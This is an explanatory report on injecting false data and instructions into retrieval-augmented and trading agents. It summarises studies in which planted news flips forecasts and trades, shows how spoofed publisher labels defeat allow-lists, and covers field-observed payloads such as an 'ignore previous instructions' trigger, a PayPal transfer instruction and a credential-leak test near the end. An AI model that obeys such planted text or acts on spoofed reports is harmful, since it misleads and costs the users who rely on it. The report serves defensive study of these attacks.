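# Context injection into retrieval-augmented language models, and whether authenticated source metadata can block spoofed live data

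## Retrieval, live data and the attacker who writes what the model reads

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns from writing collected up to some date, so by itself it has no information about this morning's share prices or last night's court ruling. Developers supply such information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for relevant material when a question arrives and adds the results to the model's prompt. Forecasting systems search the news this way, company assistants search internal files, and agents (models that can take actions by calling tools) use the results to choose their next step.

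Retrieval also exposes the system to strangers, because anyone who can write a page that the software will find can write part of the prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 studies of attacks, defences and tests, starts from the observation that the attacker need not touch the model or the user's question. Context injection means getting attacker-written text into the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, question, retrieved passages, tool results and stored memory. One proposed remedy is to decide what to trust by its source, using evidence of origin that the attacker cannot write. How much protection this gives depends on who the attacker is and where in the system the check happens.

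### From a question to a sale

Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the broker Robinhood opened a trial in 2026 in which customers connect outside agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Suppose such an agent manages a small portfolio that includes shares in Harrow Freight, a fictional haulage company. The owner has told it to sell if a company in the portfolio defaults, that is, fails to pay its lenders on time. One morning a report marked "live" says that Harrow has missed an interest payment and is in default. If the agent sells and the report is false, the owner loses a sound holding at a bad price, but if it holds and the report is true, the shares can lose most of their value.

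The report reaches the decision in six steps.

1. A schedule or a price alert prompts the software to pose a question, such as whether anything has happened to Harrow that calls for a sale.
2. The software searches. Beforehand an indexing program has cut the archive into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar matters get similar numbers. The search returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest to that of the query, and many systems combine this with ordinary keyword matching.
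3. A ranking step keeps a handful. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, worked with news archives of 2,867 to 4,521 passages, each 220 words long, and their simplest forecasters read five.
4. The software joins the operator's instructions, the question and the chosen passages into one prompt.
5. The model generates an answer: a probability, or an order to sell so many shares.
6. A program passes the order to the broker, or a person reads the answer and decides.

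Bigger systems repeat this loop many times. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, a leading forecasting system, from its published description. In their version, ten agents each run up to six searches and read five passages per search, and a supervising model then compares their forecasts. The agents can read up to 300 passages for a single question, counting repeats, and a planted page enters the system if even one of those passages comes from it.

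Live data, such as a price quote or a breaking headline, can reach the model without passing through an archive or a ranking step. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a client program gives the model a list of available tools, the model returns a plan of tool calls, and the client runs them and puts the results into a final prompt. Live data is useful because it is new, but that also means nobody has had time to contradict it. Spoofed live data exploits this by presenting false content as a current report or reading from a source that did not issue it.

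*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a case similar to Harrow's. A news-reading forecaster gave a probability of 0.15 that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025. With five fabricated articles about reserve shortfalls and regulators' findings in its context, it gave a probability of 0.95. The question resolved to no.

### One stream of text

Until step 4, the software keeps the operator's instructions and each passage in separate variables, with separate fields for metadata such as publisher, author and date. Assembly usually joins all of this into one text. By default, LlamaIndex, a framework for building RAG systems, turns every metadata field into a "key: value" line, places those lines above the passage, and sends the whole to the model as text, according to its manual page *Defining and Customizing Documents*. The same lines go into the embedding, so a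 metadata field can also affect whether the search finds the passage.

A developer can hide chosen metadata fields from the model while keeping them in the program, so ordinary code can check them before anything reaches the prompt. But the check is only as reliable as the source of the field's value. If the loading program copied the publisher's name from the page, the page's author controlled that value and could have faked it.

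Once everything is combined into one text, the model has no reliable way to treat the parts differently. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. A developer can send a database the command and the user's input separately (a "parameterised query"), and the database engine will never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking which sections are data, makes attacks harder, but David C doubts that either will ever fully prevent them. He advises developers to focus on fixed, non-model safeguards that limit what the system can do.

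The telephone network once had a similar flaw. Its control tones travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a standard called Signaling System 7 fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Engineers call a signal in-band if it shares a channel with the content and out-of-band if it travels separately. An ordinary language model takes in a single stream of tokens, so other software must receive and act on any out-of-band information about a source.

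### Orders and false facts

Attackers inject two kinds of text into a model's context. Instruction injection adds orders for the model to follow. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model complies. False-data injection adds false claims, such as a report that Harrow has defaulted, without giving any orders.

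The usual definitions of prompt injection cover only the first. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions, but a false default report can work without being treated as instructions. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent's policy is to take news as evidence and act on it, and plausible false news fits that policy. The agent sells Harrow because its owner told it to sell on a default, so a defence that looks for broken rules won't detect the attack.

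*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) shows that a detector trained to catch injected instructions can miss false facts. Rai trained a small model to read the user's question together with the retrieved text and flag text that tries to redirect the assistant. On test data from the same generator as the training data, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless items. But it passed as safe 298 of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark whose passages state fabricated answers and contain no instructions. A filter based on patterns of suspicious wording caught none of them, and the same small model before training caught 14.3%, so the training apparently made it worse at catching false facts. Rai treats false facts as outside the detector's purpose, which seems fair. This is a single-author preprint,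 and the 99.4% comes from synthetic text, but the failure on false facts follows from the design and would probably recur in a better test.

Could someone train a filter on false news instead? Wang and Saxena argue that a filter confined to the text of one item runs into a limit. Write D for the filter, with D = 1 when it blocks an item. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested and a true one can share wording, length and structure, and differ only in whether the arrest happened, which is not a property of the text. If false and genuine reports look alike in every feature that D uses, then

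P(D = 1 | false) = P(D = 1 | genuine),

and a filter that blocks 90% of the false reports also blocks 90% of the real ones. In practice the resemblance is imperfect and a filter gets some purchase. Zhang and Stadie ran a detector of machine-written text over their fabricated articles, and about a third of those about shares fell outside the range of genuine news, though few of those about sports, politics and economic releases did. That is a test of who typed the article, however, and a careful liar can type his own. When the researchers asked forecasting models outright whether a passage was fabricated, the models answered yes to the fabrications and also to nearly half of the genuine news.

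The argument applies only to filters that judge each item in isolation, from its text, before anyone has verified it, and not to checks against other outlets, market data or the item's origin.

### A letterhead and a telephone call

Suppose a firm receives a letter on a supplier's letterhead, asking for future payments to go to a new bank account. The letterhead is an in-band label, a statement about the source that travels inside material the sender controls, so anyone can forge it. A careful clerk calls the supplier on the number the firm already has on file and asks whether it sent the letter. This call is authentication, a check that a message came from the named source and that nobody altered it on the way. Software usually does this check cryptographically. The clerk's note of the call, kept in the firm's own records, is out-of-band metadata because the letter's sender cannot edit it.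 Calling the number printed on the letter would not authenticate it, because that number is also in-band.

Suppose the firm's payment system refuses any change of account until such a note exists. This rule is a provenance gate. Provenance means where data came from and whose hands it passed through, and a provenance gate is software outside the model that lets data count only if its provenance passes a check. In this example, the gate is outside the clerk's judgement of the letter. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists ways of validating a document that include digital signatures, certificates, examining the document's metadata and analysing its content. All of these help against honest mistakes, but a hostile author may have written the metadata and content himself, so they are no better evidence of the document's origin than the letterhead.

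A system can place a gate at two points. An admission gate decides which items may enter the context, so an unverified report about Harrow never reaches the model. A decision gate lets the model read the report but prevents it from determining the sale. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace the same path in three stages: retrieved text shapes the agent's picture of the world, that picture shapes a plan, and the plan is checked against the system's permissions. They propose attaching source labels and integrity tags where data enters and enforcing policy where the system grants permission. As Wang and Saxena put it, "a signature binds origin, not truth", so neither gate establishes that the report is true.

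The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 64 attack studies, 42 of which concern content planted before retrieval. Only four of its 56 defence studies work mainly on the integrity and provenance of the stored material.

### Five attackers

Whether a provenance gate saves the holding in Harrow depends on what the attacker controls. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort attackers on language-model systems by access, from outsiders who control a web page to insiders with privileged accounts. For source checks, it helps to distinguish five types of attacker, from least to most powerful.

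The publisher is an attacker who can only post an article, a social-media message or a paid press release. Zhang and Stadie's attacker knows the forecasting question but not the system that will answer it, sees neither the search queries nor the results, and writes an article containing no instructions. Wang and Saxena's attacker has a public account on a platform such as X. Neither needs to break into anything, because commercial search indices carry paid press-release wires and low-reputation outlets alongside the major papers. A list of approved publishers keeps this attacker out, as long as the publisher field is accurate and no approved outlet reprints paid releases without checking them.

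An attacker who can write metadata as well as text controls the listed publisher, author and time of publication. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested an approved-publisher list against attackers with and without this ability. Five fabricated articles carrying the names of obscure publishers flipped 74% of the eligible forecasts without the list and 14% with it. When the articles carried a spoofed publisher name, they flipped 77% despite the list, because it checked names that the attacker had supplied.

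A channel imitator goes further and runs a service that passes for the real live feed. The Harrow report arrives with the right format and fields, over a connection that looks like the news agency's own. An agent that recognises its feed by name or layout will accept the report. But the imitator lacks the agency's credentials, so an agent that requires proof of identity from the other end of the connection will reject the feed.

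That check does not stop an attacker with valid credentials, whether an employee or an outsider with an employee's password, because the message really does come from the agency's system. Wang and Saxena recount that on 23 April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Even a perfect check of which account posted the message would have accepted it, because the account was genuine. Protection has to come from a second independent source, a cap on how much effect one report can have, or controls inside the agency.

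The key holder has a copy of the secret key a source uses to sign its messages. An insider has to work through the publisher's systems, where an editor may notice the false item or a log may record it. The key holder can forge a default notice on his own computer. It will verify as Harrow's, and Harrow will have no record of it. His notices will keep passing verification until someone discovers the theft and everyone who relies on the key stops accepting it.

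## How planted reports change a model's forecasts and trades

A planted report has to get through two stages before it changes anything. The system's search must return it, and then the model must follow it. Write r for the chance that the search returns the report, f for the chance that the model moves to the attacker's side after reading it, and b for the chance that the forecast moves there anyway. Among forecasts that pointed the other way to begin with ("opposed" forecasts), the share that ends up on the attacker's side is

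flip rate = r × f + (1 − r) × b.

The last term is needed because models answer with some randomness, so a forecast near the dividing line can cross it when the same model rereads the same news. Zhang and Stadie measured the stages separately. To measure f, they ran a forced test that placed a fabricated article at the top of the model's context. To measure r and the overall flip rate, they added the article to the news archive and let each system search as usual.

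### Once the model has read it

The forced test covered 183 questions about share prices, such as a company's return over the next five days, and 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters, and from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on outcomes. For each question, a language model that was not being tested wrote one news story about an invented event. The five forecasting models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. All the genuine news dated from months in 2026 about which these models had practically no information. When the researchers asked them about some twenty dated events without supplying any news, the models answered "unknown" every time.

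In a simple forecaster that reads five passages, one fabricated story flipped 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that it contradicted. Rerunning the forecaster without the story flipped 17% of those stock forecasts, and about 5% of market forecasts flipped when the story stayed out of the context. Forecasts flipped most often on politics (88%) and least often on sports (51%).

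To test whether any new article would have had this effect, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article that the system hadn't retrieved in the same top position. It changed the decision (up, down, or too small a move to act on) in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for the fabricated article. The median change in the forecast was 0.2 percentage points with the genuine article and 1.0 with the fabricated one. So about a third of the effect on decisions comes from having a new document at the top, and the rest comes from the fabricated claim.

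The genuine articles in this control were ordinary news, not written to settle the question, so the comparison doesn't show that models follow a falsehood more readily than an equally dramatic truth. They probably follow both alike. This complicates defense, because the owner of the Harrow shares wants an agent that reacts strongly to one decisive report.

### Whether the model can tell

The models' suspicion is hard to use, because it falls on so much genuine news as well. Across 975 passages, which Zhang and Stadie showed one at a time to four of the models, they flagged 98% of the fabrications and 46% of the genuine passages. The false-alarm rate ran from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. Suppose that one retrieved passage in a hundred is planted. Then the share of flagged passages that really are planted is

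(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.46) ≈ 0.02,

and 98 of every 100 alarms fall on real news.

The models did much better on an easier question, picking out the fabricated passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated. So they can partly tell which passage looks wrong. But a model forecasting in practice is never told how many passages are fabricated, and when none are, the same question would lead it to flag a genuine article.

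Without prompting, the models' explanations rarely included doubts about whether the invented event was real. The event was the stated reason for 95% of the simple forecaster's attacked forecasts, and only 6% of its written explanations included such doubts. Another model classified the explanations, and one of the researchers spot-checked the results. The supervising model in the AIA Forecaster did somewhat better. In 29% of attacked runs, it flagged that the story rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But its rules let it replace the agents' average only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs in the forced test. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs. Eleven of those overrides moved the forecast towards the fabrication, because the supervisor's follow-up searches had returned the same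 article.

A model can become more confident after reading two contradictory reports. Zhang and Stadie gave forecasting models two fabricated stories pointing in opposite directions. None of the 614 written explanations hedged on the direction, though 83% mentioned the conflict. Only 31% of the forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% when neither story was present. The order of the stories also mattered. In one pair of runs about Texas Instruments, the model forecast a gain of 4.0% when the favourable story came first and a loss of 6.5% when it came second. That is an extreme case; across the whole test, putting a story first was worth about nine points.

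### Getting into the search results

The attack works only if a forecaster both retrieves the planted article and follows it. The simple forecasters mostly escaped because they searched poorly and rarely retrieved the article. Four of the five single-search designs returned it in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, a hybrid that combines keyword matching with embeddings and then re-ranks the results, returned it in 15%.

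Besides the AIA Forecaster, Zhang and Stadie rebuilt xAI's ForecastBench entry, here called the Grok system, which averages eight independent runs that can each search up to six times. Both systems search well, and the planted article reached at least one agent or run in about nine cases out of ten. A side experiment suggests why. Adding eight copies of a story to the archive instead of one raised the hybrid's chance of finding it only from 21% to 28%, since the copies competed for the same query. Four stories that described the same event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. One article is enough for a system with ten agents because each agent words its searches differently, so the searches themselves cover different angles.

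The table gives the results when each system did its own searching. The first figure in each cell is the share of runs that found the article, and the second is the flip rate.

| Questions | Single search (hybrid) | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
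| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The stock row shows 33% for both systems, but the causes differ, which is a good reason to keep the stages separate. The hybrid system's search returned the article in 17% of runs. Its opposed forecasts flipped 76% of the time when the article was returned and 20% of the time when it wasn't, so the formula gives 0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20, or about 29%. More than half of that is noise that would have appeared without an attacker. The AIA Forecaster retrieved the article in 88% of runs, and the article caused most of its 33%.

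The AIA figure is not higher partly because, when AIA does its own searches, a run counts as exposed even if only one of its ten agents found the article. In the forced test, which showed the article to all ten, 54% of AIA's opposed stock forecasts flipped. Each agent also reads about 22 passages, so a single story has less influence than it would among five. This dilution depends on the model, however. When the two large systems ran on Grok 4.20, their forecasts flipped in 96% and 93% of opposed cases in the forced test, about the same as with a single call to Grok 4.20.

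The 90% retrieval figure may be too high for the live web, where a planted article has far more competition. Both large systems are reconstructions that searched a frozen archive of a few thousand passages. Results on questions about whether a price would stand above some level hint at the effect of competition. The archive held so many genuine price reports that searches returned the planted story only 5% of the time, though it flipped 88% of opposed forecasts once the model had read it. Competition may therefore offer some protection for heavily reported figures, but a breaking story about a small haulage company has few competitors in its first hour.

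### A larger archive and a stricter filter

*The Corroboration Illusion* used a much bigger archive of 17.4 million news articles from about 10,600 publishers, with 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. Its forecasters ran on small open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They wrote search queries, retrieved twenty articles, graded each for relevance from 1 to 6, summarised the best and took the median of five forecasts. Searches returned the planted articles 84% of the time, so a small archive can't fully explain the high rates in Zhang and Stadie's test. However, the experimenters inserted the articles directly, so they didn't have to get a real crawler to pick them up.

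When the articles pushed towards "yes", one article flipped 56% of opposed forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. These raw rates overstate the effect of the push, because five supposedly balanced articles on the topic also flipped 30% of forecasts upwards in the study's control. Subtracting that 30% leaves 44 points for the five-article attack. The study has no such control for one article or for ten, so the 56% and the 89% both include an unknown share of forecasts that balanced articles would also have flipped.

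The drift occurs because these small models raise their probabilities whenever they have more to read. Their average rose from 0.20 with no documents to 0.46 with three to five, though only 15% of the questions resolved to yes. However, the sample "balanced" article used as a control for Tether reports subpoenas and missed reserve requirements, which would make most readers think insolvency more likely. If other controls resemble it, subtracting their effect understates the effect of the attack.

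For system builders, the most useful finding is that a forecaster with stricter relevance filtering did better on clean news but worse under attack. The basic forecaster kept up to ten articles with a relevance grade of 4 or more. The stricter version kept up to five with a grade of 5 or more, and had instructions to weigh base rates (how often such things happen in general) and to treat single-source reports sceptically. Planted articles shifted the stricter version's probabilities by 0.22 net of the control, against 0.18 for the basic version. They also flipped 77% of its opposed forecasts, against 74% for the basic version, though this difference is within the margin of error.

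A relevance filter measures whether a text is about the question, so an attacker who knows the question can write articles that score well. Planted articles earned an average relevance grade of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, which journalists wrote without knowing the question. Raising the minimum grade therefore removed mostly genuine news. Planted articles took 4.1 of the ten places in the basic version's context (41%) and 3.7 of the five in the stricter version's (74%).

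### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Such an attack doesn't make forecasts worse on average, so an operator who monitors accuracy might not notice it. In Zhang and Stadie's forced test on stocks, the forecasters got the direction right 48% of the time on clean news and 52% of the time under attack, a difference within noise.

The harm appears when the results are split by whether the planted story happened to point the right way. On the 87 questions where it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. On the 96 where it pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. Together these give

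(87 × 15% + 96 × 86%) / 183 ≈ 52%.

The researchers fixed each story's direction before anyone knew the outcome. The directions were right about half the time, so the losses and gains cancelled out. The forecast becomes largely the attacker's guess, so a user who trades on it takes the side the attacker picked, and a real attacker can pick the side that benefits shares he already holds. The same pattern appeared on stock questions from ForecastBench, where average accuracy barely moved (55% to 56%) but accuracy on questions whose story pointed the wrong way fell from 51% to 27%. The effect was weaker over longer periods. In the forced test, the simple forecaster flipped in 72% of opposed cases at seven days and 54% at thirty.

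*The Corroboration Illusion* measured forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. Planted articles that pushed the basic forecaster towards "yes" worsened its score from 0.25 to 0.45. Those that pushed it towards "no" improved the score to 0.22, because most of the questions resolved to no and the model had been overestimating the probability of yes. An operator who monitored only the score would have mistaken the second attack for an improvement in the model.

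### From a forecast to an order

Wang and Saxena studied agents that make trading decisions rather than only forecasts. Their reference agent is about 130 lines of code with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. It reads recent prices, technical indicators (figures computed from past prices, such as moving averages), its current position and the news, then returns an order to buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. The test covered 15 US stocks and roughly 10,000 decisions. An attack counted as a success if it changed the action or the quantity from what the agent chose on clean news. The agent's decisions never changed in 150 repeat runs on clean news, so the noise that complicates the forecasting studies is absent here. Wang and Saxena put each fabricated item straight into the agent's feed, so their figures measure only how the agent responded to it, not whether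 a real feed would have carried it.

Planted information succeeded 62% of the time and planted orders 14%. Among the types of planted information, single concrete claims succeeded most often (79%), followed by fake panels of technical indicators (65%), the same conclusion attributed to several sources (62%), a lopsided selection of evidence (53%) and vague talk of a change in sentiment (51%). Two claims, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Some of the planted orders told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have, but excluding them only raises the success rate for orders to 16%.

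The changes were mostly the ones the attacker wanted. In a separate set of tests based on types of real market events, 87% of successful attacks produced the intended trade. In most of the rest, false bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase instead of selling. Adding up to 240 generic economic headlines to the feed did not change the success rate on the three stocks tested, but nobody tested what happens when a genuine report about the same company contradicts the fake.

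Wang and Saxena's arrest story succeeded every time, but when they removed either the source or the urgent phrasing, success fell to zero, although the alleged arrest remained. They conclude that the agent responds to surface marks of credibility. That may be right, but the evidence is limited to one story on one stock, with five runs for each wording. They also counted a mention of a trading halt as a source cue, though a halt is itself news that bears on the price. A careful human would also give less weight to an arrest that no authority has confirmed. The result also seems at odds with *The Corroboration Illusion*, in which changing the publisher's name on an article made no difference to the forecast. Models may respond differently to a source named in a sentence than to a publisher named in a label.

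The fake indicator panels also had an uneven effect. They changed the decision 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held, and 12% of the time when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that a fake panel can create a trade where the agent had planned none but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. However, they describe the panels as written to favour buying, and an agent that already means to buy has no reason to change its order after reading one. This is another explanation for at least part of the gap, so the 12% is weak evidence that the agent resists fake panels.

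In a two-month replay of real prices for six stocks, each false piece of good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. A sustained campaign of false good news left the average account $1,309 better off than without the attack, largely because one chip maker's shares rose. A campaign of false bad news left it $309 worse off. The attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but whether the victim made money depended on the market, so account balances, like average accuracy, are a poor way to detect the attack.

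### Whether stronger models will resist by themselves

Some evidence suggests that this is a problem with cheap models. Wang and Saxena replayed their five strongest attacks on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. The success rate of the fake indicator panel fell from 20% to zero, and that of the fake agreement among sources fell from 53% to zero. They attribute the drops to the larger model comparing these items with the real indicators in its context and detecting the conflict.

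The success rate of the planted facts fell only from 100% to 93%. Across the five attacks, the success rate against GPT-5, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was 45%, about the same as the 44% against GPT-4o. The planted facts didn't change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks it didn't hold, but they reversed its decisions on the three it did, and the fake indicator panel worked 60% of the time. The test used five stocks with three runs each, so no single percentage deserves much weight, but the success rates don't fall steadily as models improve.

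Zhang and Stadie's newer models don't either. On the prediction-market questions, four of them, from four companies, flipped in 73% to 77% of opposed cases, a narrow range for systems that otherwise differ so much. This is probably because capability helps a model notice when a report conflicts with other information in front of it, and an invented default at Harrow conflicts with nothing. The default would have happened this morning, after the model's training ended, and the company's accounts and last week's share price are consistent with either a default or no default.

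A model can also appear immune because of how a test presents the attack. When Wang and Saxena appended their fake items under a marker that identified them as adversarial, which a real attacker would not include, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When they placed the same items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines, it changed its decision 46% of the time, and three other models changed theirs in 60% to 72% of trials.

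Rearranging several copies of a model changed the attack's success rate more than replacing the model did. When three analyst agents reported to an aggregator, which then briefed the trading agent, the success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, it stayed at 74%, because the debate turned the planted story into an apparent consensus. The aggregator arrangement looks like the best defence in the study, but Wang and Saxena measured its drawbacks on quiet days, with no breaking news in the feed. Since true and false reports can read alike, a team of agents that dismisses most false reports based on the text and the indicators will presumably dismiss true ones too, and the owner of the Harrow shares would then keep them through a real default.

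In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on opinions instead of trades. They had a model rewrite biased or false statements with invented statistics, case studies and authoritative phrasing, then put the result in the prompt with a hidden instruction to work it into relevant answers. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it supported the statement. With the more effective of two rewriting models, 27 of 33 answers from GPT-5.4 and 28 of 33 from Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher. They report that almost all the remaining resistance came from a separate filter that blocked the input before the model saw it.

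This attack combines a planted instruction with planted facts, so its result, which sounds worse than those of the news attacks, can't be attributed to the facts alone. The invented evidence had less effect when supplied as plain context without the instruction, because the models treated it as material to quote rather than as their own view. The attacker also needs a way to insert the instruction, for instance by running a chatbot service built on someone else's model. The experiment supports only the claim that false evidence helps a statement get past a model's safety training, and it doesn't measure what a published article can do alone.

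### What has happened outside the laboratory

The security company Forcepoint recently found ten sets of hidden instructions for AI agents on web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One gave full directions for sending $5,000 through a PayPal link. Others told coding assistants to delete files, or asked agents for a secret key. Some were more of a nuisance, such as an instruction to credit a particular consultant with the page's content and recommend his services. The article doesn't say how many agents obeyed or name any victims, so it shows that people are attempting these attacks but not how often they succeed.

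One of Forcepoint's ten examples falsely claims that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. It is phrased as a fact but works only if the model treats it as a rule. None of the examples resembles a false news report. This is unsurprising because the common triggers that Forcepoint lists are phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and a search for such phrases will miss an article that contains only false claims.

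The documented cases of planted facts come from markets, and the known victims are people and conventional trading programs. Zhang and Stadie cite two cases besides the false Associated Press message of 2013. In May 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's filing system, and the shares rose 20%. In September 2021 a fake press release on a commercial newswire announced that Walmart would work with the cryptocurrency Litecoin, which gained about 30% before Walmart denied it. Both cases show that planted reports reach real feeds and move real prices, but they predate the retail trading agents that Wang and Saxena describe, so they are not evidence that a language model has acted on one. If an agent did trade on such a report today, its log would show an ordinary order following ordinary-looking news, and its owner might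 never learn the real reason for the trade.

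## What models do with source labels, and how such labels are forged

*The Corroboration Illusion* found that which publisher's name appeared on a fabricated article made almost no difference to how much the article raised a model's forecasts. An operator might have expected the name to matter, because people discount a story about a default when it comes from a website they have never heard of, and models learn from a great deal of text in which people do so. The paper put three kinds of publisher name on identical articles: major wire services such as Reuters, obscure websites, and the outlets that appear most often in the archive. The articles raised the forecaster's probabilities by an average of 0.215 under the wire services' names, 0.212 under the obscure names and 0.214 under the frequent ones. The margin of error on the first figure is about 0.015, so the three are practically the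 same.

The paper concludes that the forecaster ignores provenance, but the publisher's name may never have reached the step that produces the forecast. The system first reduces each article to at most eight bullet points and then forecasts from those. The published prompts have no separate field for a publisher, and the summarising prompt lists observations, data, predictions and analysis, but not who wrote them. If the name was lost there, we would expect three equal shifts. The forecaster was also a small model. A publisher's name therefore gave no protection in this system, but the result is weak evidence about how a larger model would treat a name included directly in its input.

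### Enforcing a label without verifying it

Ordinary code can act on a source label even when the model doesn't use it. The same study tested an allow-list that kept only articles from the archive's 2,000 most frequent publishers. The list almost completely stopped the attack from obscure publishers. Forecasts still flipped 14% of the time, close to the 12% that flip when only the random seed changes. The list also did not reduce accuracy on clean news, where the Brier score was 0.248 with it and 0.250 without it. But spoofed publisher names brought the flip rate back to 77% and the average shift to 0.213.

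Enforcing a label means applying a rule to it regardless of how the model interprets the text, while verifying it means authenticating the source it names. The allow-list enforced its rule on every article but verified none of the labels, like a clerk who pays only approved suppliers but identifies them by the name on the letterhead. *The Corroboration Illusion* recommends replacing plain labels with signed feeds or verified domains.

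The 77% figure applies when an attacker can write the publisher field, as he can when an archive copies the name from the page. If the crawler instead records the web domain it connected to, he has to get his article onto an approved domain, which is harder. That may still not be hard enough, because the list ranked publishers by how much they publish, not by how carefully they check, so a newswire that carries paid press releases could rank high.

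Software could instead verify the publisher properly, print the name in the prompt, and leave its use to the model. Whether that helps depends on how models respond to labels, and the evidence on this is more mixed than the three equal shifts suggest.

### Tasks in which a label changes the output

Source labels affect which documents a model cites. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral a question with ten retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer, and asked for an answer with citations. Each document had a label attributing it to a human or a large language model (LLM), and Abolghasemi swapped the labels without changing the text. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations were correct when the useful document had the "human" label and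 44.8% when it had the "LLM" label. For GPT-4, the figures were 66.1% and 60.3%.

Accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 answered 79.0% of the questions correctly with the first labelling and 76.2% with the second, and GPT-4 answered 77.6% and 75.8%. This does not prove that labels affect only the credit, because the answer was in a single document, and a model that discounted it had no competing document to use instead. Neither this experiment nor the forecasting one presented two contradictory reports under names of different standing, the case in which a source label should matter most. The models are also old; the version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023.

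A label can also influence an answer without appearing in the model's explanation. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) gave models short factual records and added one kind of metadata at a time: dates of validity, then confidence scores and notes of conflict, then provenance (a web address, the date of extraction and a count of verifications). On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, the provenance step raised scores by 0.049 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the right answer. About 40% of that gain came from removing a distracting identifier at the same step, and the rest from the source details. Yet GPT-4.1-mini almost never mentioned provenance in its written reasoning, and when the prompt told it to cite the provenance of each claim, it did so in 3% of responses.

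Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that respectable source names make a model more likely to answer rather than decline when the context is incomplete. If they are right, the effect would be of little use to the owner of the Harrow shares, who wants the agent to compare sources, not just become more confident when it sees a familiar name. The suggestion also bears on the claim in *The Corroboration Illusion* that its forecaster's reasoning never takes the publisher into account. A label that the reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced the forecaster, so the three equal shifts are much better evidence that it had no influence.

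Telling a model to use a trust label can make its answers less accurate. Without such an instruction, reversing every confidence score in the records made no difference to accuracy. When Zerhoudi and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to weigh claims by confidence, the share of responses that mentioned the scores rose from 14% to 70%, but accuracy on questions about dated facts fell by 0.192. Asked which team the American footballer Peyton Manning played for as of 2012, the model chose an older record with a confidence of 0.9 over the record that began in 2012. The test involved no attacker, but an attacker who could write the scores could presumably exploit a model that follows them.

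### Labels that grant permission

The largest effects come from labels that look like permissions. In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Zhu (2026) planted a made-up credential, such as an access key, in a retrieved document. The system's instructions forbade the model to reveal exact values, but the user asked for the exact line containing the credential. Zhu then added lines resembling metadata to the document, for instance describing it as an official internal note or stating that its policy allowed exact quotation. None of these lines was a command. Each condition had 200 trials.

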